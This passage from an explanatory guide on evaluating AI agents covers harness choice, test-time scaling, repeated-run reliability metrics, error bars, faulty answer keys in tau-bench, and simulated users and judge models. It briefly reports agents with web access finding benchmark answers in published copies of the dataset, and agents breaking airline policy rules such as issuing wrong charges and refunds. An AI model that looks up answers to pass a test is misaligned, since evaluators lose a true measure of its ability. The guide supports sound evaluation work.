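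Chance could also account for some of the fall. All the published percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 problems per task. If so, the fall from 58% to 42% is a difference of eight problems, and two equally good methods could differ by that much. The rise on the memos would be 28 problems, far too many for chance to explain.

ReAct helped with the matching programs because a search that starts from one program can find others with the same purpose. RLM sorted the programs into broad groups, but each group contained many near-copies with small changes in behaviour. The sorting used up much of RLM's effort and still left too many candidates to compare.

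An evaluator can estimate the most GPT-5.6 Sol can do by choosing the best method for each task on one set of problems and measuring it on another. Choosing and measuring on the same problems gives an average of 76.5%, which is too high because luck will have raised some of the best scores.

#### How the harness changes a comparison of models

With direct reading, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60.0% and GLM-5.3 averaged 9.5%. With OpenCode, they scored 40.5% and 38.0%, so an evaluator who used only OpenCode would have judged the two models about equal. Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% with direct reading to 38.5% with OpenCode. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 10% to 25% with its best harness, while Kimi K2.6 never scored above 1.5%.

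The token budget complicates the comparison. Gemini's attempts with mini-swe-agent averaged 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens on every task, so many probably reached the limit, and a larger budget might have raised its score. Kimi's attempts at program tracing with OpenCode averaged 5.9 million tokens, nearly twice the stated limit, so the models didn't all have the same budget in practice.

### Why ShellBench's harnesses scored alike

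By December 2026 Koc and colleagues had extended ShellBench, their set of 100 everyday tasks, to 19 models. Eighteen of these ran in all five harnesses, and the average score across models ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7% depending on the harness. On LongHarness Bench, the average across its five models ranged from 15.4% with ReAct to 33.8% with mini-swe-agent.

This is probably partly because ShellBench's harnesses are more alike. All five are general-purpose agent programs that let the model read files and run commands, and none depends on a single method such as searching by meaning. The tasks also differ. Pham and colleagues designed theirs so that a good strategy saves a great deal of work, while many ShellBench runs fail in ways that a better search wouldn't fix, such as not naming every source in the restaurant task.

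Pham and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions from LongBench v2, where all five methods scored between 60% and 68%. Harnesses that score similarly on one benchmark can therefore score very differently on another.

ShellBench's averages also hide differences that cancel out:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
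| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 38.1% | 49.4% |
| Average of 18 models | 44.7% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 42.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code and lost to it by 4.7 in Codex. A model doesn't always do best in its own company's harness. Fable did better in Hermes than in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Astra did slightly better in Pi than in OpenAI's Codex.

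The gap between a typical model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points, while the gap between the best and worst model in a typical harness was 47.9 points. Among the five highest-scoring models, the harness gap was 9.6 points and the model gap was 7.9. This second comparison is a little unfair, because picking the top five guarantees that their scores are close together. But a buyer choosing between leading models is also comparing models with similar scores, and should test the harness as carefully as the model.

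Some of these gaps may come from faulty connections between a model and a harness. Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs and in none of its Pi runs. Such a failure usually means that the run produced no files. An evaluator should inspect these runs before concluding that a harness makes a model less capable.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without saved reasoning

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

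In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

This difference started a dispute in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to keeping the reasoning and compacting the context. As The Decoder reported, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out settings specific to one company to keep the comparison fair.

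Both positions are reasonable. The standard harness shows how models perform under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers will get. But using the same harness for everyone doesn't make a test neutral, because discarding the reasoning hurts a model that relies on it more than one that keeps good notes. It would also be unfair to compare OpenAI's adapted score with another company's standard score. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

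ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, with the approximate cost of running the whole test:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
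| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness and hardly any in the adapted one. An evaluator with only the standard results might wrongly conclude that the model needs maximum effort to play these games well.

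The highest reasoning effort cost the least in both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves, and each move is another paid request. Lowering the reasoning effort therefore doesn't necessarily save money on multi-step tasks.

### Longer runs and more runs

An evaluator can spend extra compute by letting one run continue longer (sequential scaling) or by starting several separate runs and choosing one result (parallel scaling). *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, February 2026) tested both on 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks covering search, coding, reasoning and tool use.

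For sequential scaling, the context budget was set in advance. Whenever the agent tried to finish early, the harness prompted it to keep working until it had used the budget. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. Agents sometimes reached a correct answer and then lost it as the context grew.

Li and colleagues define the plateau as the budget beyond which they can no longer detect an improvement. For each task, they subtract the success rate at one budget from the rate at the next. If d is the average of these gains, they calculate a cautious estimate of the true gain:

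C = d − 1.645 × s × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here s is the standard error of d, n is the number of tasks tested and N is the number in the original benchmarks. The square root makes the margin slightly smaller because the tested tasks are a sample from a finite set. If C is above zero, the gain is statistically significant. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, C was positive for each step from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens and negative for the step to 128,000, so the plateau is at 112,000.

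A negative C doesn't prove that more tokens are useless. This test used 189 tasks with one run each, so it could easily miss a small gain. Forcing an agent to continue after it tries to stop is also different from raising the limit for an agent that hasn't finished. The invoice agent may gain nothing from being told to keep checking a finished spreadsheet, but it will fail if it runs out of tokens after reading half of the messages.

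Parallel scaling looked more promising, but its gains depend on picking the correct run. Going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct run by about 50% on average, enough to take a score from 40% to 60%. To pick a run, Li and colleagues had the models judge their own runs, compare them in pairs or take a majority vote. All three methods scored below the share of tasks with a correct run, and more runs sometimes made the result worse. GPT-5 generally did worse as an outside judge than the models did at judging their own work.

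"At least one success in four" is a fair score only if the user can recognise a success. A programmer with good automated tests can run four attempts and keep the one that passes, but a bookkeeper with four different spreadsheets would have to search the mailbox to find out which is right.

Raising the reasoning effort is another way to use more compute within a run. The effect varies by model, and testing at a single level would miss it. On ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, while GPT-6 Astra rose only from 60.1% to 64.3%, so the newer model is worse at low effort and better at high effort.

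### What to report

Anyone who publishes an agent's score should state at least the following:

- The name and version of the harness, and any settings that differ from the default. Koc and colleagues used Codex 0.163.0, for instance, and a later version may behave differently.
- The tools the agent had. When Li and colleagues offered the tools for every kind of task at once, GPT-5's average fell from 60.9% to 47.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 48.4% to 45.0%.
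- The reasoning level. "High" can mean different amounts of reasoning for different models, so the number of tokens the model wrote is useful as well.
- The token limit for each run, whether it counts resent text, and how many runs reached it.
- The number of runs per task and, if there was more than one, how the evaluator chose the final answer.
- The average cost per task, including failed runs, with the prices and their date.

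Models can differ much more in cost than in score. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of runs at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at an estimated $0.19. Dividing the cost of a run by the pass rate gives a cost per success of $1.76 for Astra and $0.31 for Sol. These figures don't include the cost of finding and correcting failures, which may be far higher if a person has to do it.

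The harness also affects cost. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The model solved 53.9% of them in both the benchmark's own harness and the paper's new one, but used 9.4 million input tokens per task in the first and 1.0 million in the second. The new harness uses a second, much smaller model to shorten the history and reject unhelpful actions. The figures leave out that model's tokens, which a full cost report would include.

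Discounts for cached text can also distort a cost comparison. Providers often charge less for text that the harness has already sent, and agents resend a great deal. In LongHarness Bench, Qwen3.8-27B cost $8.59 per program-tracing problem with OpenCode, against $1.37 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Qwen's listed price per token is lower. Qwen used about two and a half times as many tokens, but Pham and colleagues also counted its resent text at full price, while applying a 90% discount to GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers would have different costs, so the report should give token counts alongside the dollar figures, with cached input, new input and output listed separately.

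## Repeating runs and measuring reliability

Even with the same model, harness and budget, an agent's results vary from run to run. A bookkeeper who uses the invoice agent every month wants it to succeed every time, but an average success rate doesn't show how likely that is.

### At least one success, or all successes

Evaluators use two measures for repeated runs: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The first comes from code generation, where automated tests can pick out the attempt that works. In their paper on τ-bench, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right each time. For k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

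To estimate them, the evaluator runs a task n times and counts the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula is 1 minus the share of those choices that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes.

Suppose the invoice agent succeeds in six of eight runs, and k is 2. The eight runs form 28 possible pairs. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 96%. Fifteen pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

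Squaring the success rate of 6/8 gives 56%, which is slightly too high because it allows choosing the same run twice. The error is larger with fewer runs. For three successes in four runs, squaring still gives 56%, but the formula gives 50%.

The evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task first and then average over tasks. If an agent always passes one task and always fails another, its average success rate and its pass^2 are both 50%. Squaring the average success rate would incorrectly give a pass^2 of 25%.

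### Three runs of each ShellBench task

Koc and colleagues ran each of ShellBench's everyday tasks three times with nearly every combination of model, harness and reasoning level. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average, passed 62.5% of its runs. It passed at least one run in 75.1% of the sets of three and all three runs in 48.8%. We can work out from these figures how many sets had exactly one or two successes. The last column of the table shows the results we would expect if every task had the same 62.5% chance of success.

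| Successes in three runs | GPT-6 Astra | If every task had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

If the agent had the same chance of passing every task, it would have passed at least once in about 95% of the sets of three runs and all three times in about 24%. In the real results, the three runs all passed or all failed much more often than this would predict, so the agent must nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others.

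The result of one run is therefore a strong predictor of the next run's result on the same task. The figures imply that another run with the same settings succeeds about 86% of the time after a success, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. Retrying a failed task therefore helps much less than the 62.5% average would suggest.

About a quarter of the sets were mixed, which may make the agent look less consistent than it is. Koc notes that some of the variation may come from the judge model, which graded each run only once.

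Two models with similar averages can differ in how often they pass all three runs. The last column below gives the share of each model's successful runs that came from sets in which all three runs succeeded.

| Model | Average | Passed all three | Successes from perfect sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
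| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |

GPT-6.2 Astra passed fewer runs than GPT-6.1 Sol but passed all three runs of a task slightly more often. The choice of harness can have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 63.0% in Claude Code and 61.0% in Pi, but it passed all three runs more often in Pi (48.3%, compared with 44.7%). Differences this small may not appear on other tasks.

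### Error bars

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work an agent might do, and another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different average. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For an average success rate p on N tasks, it can be as large as

√(p(1 − p)/N)

With 100 tasks and an average of 62.5%, the standard error is √(0.625 × 0.375/100), or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 53% to 72%. The top three models are only 1.1 points apart, which is less than one standard error.

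The standard error reaches this maximum if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, or if the evaluator runs each task once. Repeating the runs reduces the error, but only to a limit. The table shows the approximate standard error for different test designs, assuming success varies between tasks as much as it did between GPT-6 Astra's sets of three.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
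|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 tasks, three runs each | 300 | 4.2 points |
| 100 tasks, a very large number of runs each | – | 3.8 points |
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | 2.8 points |

Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 300 reduces the error far more than running the same 100 tasks three times each, although both take 300 runs. But an evaluator can't estimate pass^k without repeated runs.

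Runs of the same task aren't independent samples of the agent's ability, because they share the same request, files and grading rules. If a task contains a trap that the agent always falls into, repeated failures are still evidence about only one task. GPT-6 Astra had 4,500 runs on ShellBench, 45 for each of 100 tasks. Calculating the standard error with a sample size of 4,500 instead of 100 would give 0.7 points, which is far too small.

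Koc and colleagues report GPT-6 Astra's score in the Pi harness as 65.3 ± 0.6, where 0.6 is the standard deviation across three rounds of the same 100 tasks. This measures how much the score varies between repeat runs, but not how much it would vary with different tasks. That is enough for someone interested only in these tasks, but not for a buyer who wants to know how the agent will do on other work.

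### Comparing models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task tends to lower both scores. To account for this, the evaluator should subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each task, rather than compare only their averages. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks.

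Suppose model A passes 62 of 100 tasks and model B passes 52, with one run per task. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Similar strengths | Different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 51 | 32 |
| Only A passes | 11 | 30 |
| Only B passes | 1 | 20 |
| Neither passes | 37 | 18 |
| A's lead | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 3.3 points | 7.0 points |

In the first case, A's lead is three times its standard error, which is strong evidence that A is better at this kind of task. In the second, the lead is only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The two averages are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which case applies.

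The 1.1-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would be convincing only if its standard error were about 0.55 points or less. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation of the per-task differences in success rate could then be no more than about 5.5 points. If the two models disagreed on 12% of tasks, as in the first case above, establishing a lead of that size would take about 4,000 tasks with one run each. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that readers would need a matching record of the individual runs to estimate the uncertainty in such differences.

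### Four parts of reliability

Two agents with the same success rate and error bars can fail in different ways. If one always fails the same tasks, its user can give those tasks to someone else, but if the other fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliability separately from accuracy, using 12 metrics in four groups.

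| Group | What it measures | Main score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Average of the scores for outcome, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up after a change in the request, the tools or the data format | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1 |
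| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared error of its confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity |

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models answered 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, code and files, and handled 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Each model ran each task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off random word choice, but the results still varied. They attribute the remaining variation to technical causes, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

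#### Consistency

The outcome score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent answered 25.7% of the questions correctly but scored 0.80 for overall consistency. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. It scored 0.84 on the airline tasks.

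An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs counted as completely inconsistent. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction and now lists outcome scores from 0.55 to 0.87. The new formula slightly overestimates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

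Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more. This variation matters if an auditor has to follow every step, but the invoice agent can search by supplier one month and by date the next as long as the spreadsheet is right.

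#### Predictability

After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. The first always gives 70, which is right on average (good calibration) but doesn't help the user decide which results to check. The second gives 95 when it has succeeded and 30 when it has failed. Its ratings separate successes from failures perfectly (good discrimination), so the user can check only the low-confidence results. The first agent scores 0.79 for predictability and the second 0.97.

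Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination also generally improved on the airline tasks, but it had started low. For most models, keeping only the most confident results on those tasks raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection. On GAIA, discrimination hadn't improved noticeably, and it was worse for some of the newest models. A company therefore can't assume that an agent's low-confidence results will include most of its mistakes.

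#### Safety

A judge model looked for broken rules in the full record of each run and weighted each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, still scores 0.97 for safety. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare but serious failures. Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on the airline tasks.

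### Rewording a request and breaking a tool

For one robustness test, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, using the abbreviations, fragments and typos of ordinary users. A question about the population of France's capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In another, the researchers made tools fail, for instance with a timeout or server error. A third changed the format of data, such as dates and field names.

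| Change | Share of accuracy kept, average of 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Technical faults | 97% |
| New data formats | 95% |
| Reworded requests | 86% |

In Princeton's tests, rewording hurt every agent more than technical faults did, on average across the two benchmarks. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy after rewording. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77%, falling from 68.5% accuracy to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less damage on the airline benchmark because its tools allow only a few valid ways to complete each request. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently can end up doing an entirely different web search.

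The result is useful for test design, but it doesn't show that agents handle unreliable tools well, because the faults were mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail only 10.5% of the time, so a fault would reach the agent in about 2% of its calls. An agent that made ten calls would encounter no faults in about 81% of its runs.

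Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but the automatic filter removed only formatting errors and very short versions. If a rewording leaves out a required answer format, an agent could fail even though its answer is otherwise correct. For the invoice agent, the evaluator could ask for "bills over $500 dated March" in some runs, but a person should check that each new wording still requires the same six rows.

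### Whether reliability is falling behind

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over about two years of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

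The size of the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability depends partly on the scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability, so reliability has much less room to improve. Comparing how far each measure falls short of a perfect score is fairer. From the lowest value to the highest, that shortfall shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less.

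The evidence is also narrow. With only 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 7.8 points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and all three companies have since released stronger models. I'm convinced that reliability should be measured separately, but the study can't show how fast today's agents are improving.

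In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that reliability won't matter once agents are accurate enough. They reply that high-stakes work without human supervision needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that current kinds of agents are on track to reach it. They concede that extending the trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

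### How many successes are enough

Demonstrating a very high success rate takes far more runs than most benchmarks include. An agent that fails 30% of the time still has a 6% chance of passing eight runs in a row, so eight successes are weak evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 99.9%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 300,000 for a rate of 99.999%.

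Those runs should also use different tasks. Running the invoice agent 3,000 times on one mailbox could show that it handles that mailbox reliably, but another might contain a kind of invoice that it always misses. A bookkeeping firm could use a script to generate thousands of mailboxes with known answers, although these may lack the oddities of real ones. If the firm can't run that many tests, it should keep a person checking the spreadsheets before anyone pays the invoices.

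## Checking the tasks and the grading

Running a task more times doesn't correct an error in its answer key. If the key for the invoice task wrongly includes the $540 invoice, an agent that does everything right will fail all 3,000 runs, and the narrow error bars will make the result look trustworthy. To find the mistake, the evaluator has to check the task itself.

### Faulty tasks

In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent serves a simulated customer. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts 25. In nine of these, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had faults in the database or the grading.

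Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, give two typical examples of wrong keys:

- A shop customer wants to exchange an item. The policy requires a different version of the product, but the key exchanges the item for itself.
- An airline passenger complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the key gives the passenger a $150 certificate.

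In both cases, an agent that follows the policy fails. Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks left out necessary details. In one of these tasks, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one counts as correct in the answer key.

They corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, with three runs per task.

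| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. Some of the gains may come from clearer instructions that made the tasks easier, rather than from the removal of unfair failures.

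Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks instead of correcting them, which raised the average chance of passing a task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. They removed exactly half of the tasks, so these figures imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty ones, which even capable agents could hardly ever pass reliably.

To find the faults, they looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used these patterns to write instructions for judge models, which read the records and the answer keys without seeing the official results. They then checked the judges' findings by hand. This approach is better at finding keys that reject correct work than keys that accept wrong work, because tasks that agents pass too easily stand out less.

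Tasks can also break after publication as software and websites change. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks for version 2.1 of its command-line benchmark. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable, and none remains unsolved.

### Old scores on corrected tasks

Sierra's README for *tau2 bench* lists more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench. The fixes draw on an analysis by Cuadron and colleagues, and include removing wrong steps from the answer keys, clarifying instructions and correcting impossible requirements.

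Such fixes also make old and new scores hard to compare. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) regraded 800 saved airline runs after Sierra changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The verdict changed in 77 runs. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking. Regrading can't show what the agents would have done with clearer instructions.

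Sierra's regrading command rebuilt the telecom environment without the customer's tools. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command only printed warnings and still returned a score. Evaluators should therefore publish the task and grader versions with each score, and list the verdicts that change after an update.

### Valid tasks and valid grading

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, propose the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has a part on reporting and two parts on validity:

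- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its grader varied the numbers in the test inputs but never their shape. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, and this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

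The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, an agent that gave only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks that the empty agent passed, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Correcting the $150 certificate task creates another task that an agent can pass this way.

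An agent with a score of 50% is therefore only 12 points ahead of one that does nothing. Evaluators can publish the do-nothing score next to the agents' scores, or they can require evidence that the agent did the work. If the invoice agent gets a mailbox with no qualifying invoices, for instance, it should have to search the mailbox and report that it found none.

### Runs that the grader skipped

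A grader can also fail to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models in several harnesses on nine benchmarks. Its general-purpose harness trailed a harness written for τ-bench by 13 points on the airline tasks that involve the database. That gap alone doesn't show that a general-purpose agent is much worse at customer service, because a grader failure could also lower the score.

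Liu found that 98% of the runs in the specialised harness had been graded, but only 51% of those in the general one. τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for example when the customer sends a closing signal. The general harness often sent a last message and quit before the customer could reply, so the run went ungraded and the leaderboard recorded it as a failure.

When Liu graded the missing runs, the general harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. But most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because they don't require a change to the database. On tasks that do require a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault and added a warning. Publishing the share of runs that reached the grader would have revealed the fault immediately.

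### Leaked answers

Kapoor and colleagues also tested a harness from τ-bench's official code that puts worked examples in the prompt. After paying for the runs, they found while analysing the records that some of the examples were actual test tasks. The team removed the results on December 8, 2025, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page. An evaluator can prevent this by searching the prompt and the agent's files for text from the test before starting the runs.

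Agents with web access can also look up the answers. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, where an agent found the correct answer in a published copy of the dataset or in a paper.

Contamination of the training data is harder to detect. A model may have learned from published tasks and their solutions, and outsiders usually can't inspect what it was trained on. Evaluators can compare its score on the published tasks with its score on new ones of the same kind. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests contamination, provided they aren't harder.

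One defence is to keep the tasks private. But outsiders then can't check them for faults like those in τ-bench, and the tasks may still leak if the evaluator sends them to a company that keeps its customers' data. Developers who see their scores repeatedly can also adjust a model to suit a private test without reading the tasks.

The other usual defence is to keep writing new tasks. Yehudai and colleagues report a trend towards benchmarks that developers update continuously. A program can write some of the tasks. In τ²-bench, a program creates the telecom tasks by combining small faults in a customer's phone or account, generating a solution and checking that it works in a fresh environment. *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide, puts the number of generated tasks at 2,285. They fall into only three families: mobile data, phone service and picture messages. A model trained on tasks from the same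 generator could learn its patterns without memorising any answers, and a bug in the generator could spoil hundreds of tasks.

### Simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared these conversations with ones in which 31 models played the customers. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once and rarely seemed unsure, and when the agent made a mistake they usually tried something else instead of complaining. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people.

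To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. At each level, they calculated the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. The average gap was 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer and 17.2 points with GPT-5.1. Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o did almost as well as another group of people would have. Yet GPT-5.1 was closer to people in its style and reactions to mistakes, so a more lifelike customer doesn't necessarily give a more accurate score.

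The human results aren't a perfect standard either. The participants were role-playing, and people with a real flight to catch might behave differently.

Evaluators can also check the simulated user by reading its replies. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of 312 replies, or 1.3%, were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 6% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one wrong reply. This check also can't show whether correct replies were more helpful than a person's would be. The same agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and 44.5% with GPT-5, so evaluators should use the same simulated user for every agent they compare.

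### Judge models

Zhou and colleagues also asked models to rate the conversations. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale. Evaluators can find such errors by having people label a sample of runs, as in ShellBench. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the sample exclude runs used to write the judge's instructions and include enough runs with each verdict.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had two people decide whether 39 successful runs had earned their passes. They agreed on 34, or 87.2%. But when most runs belong in the same category, two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

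κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

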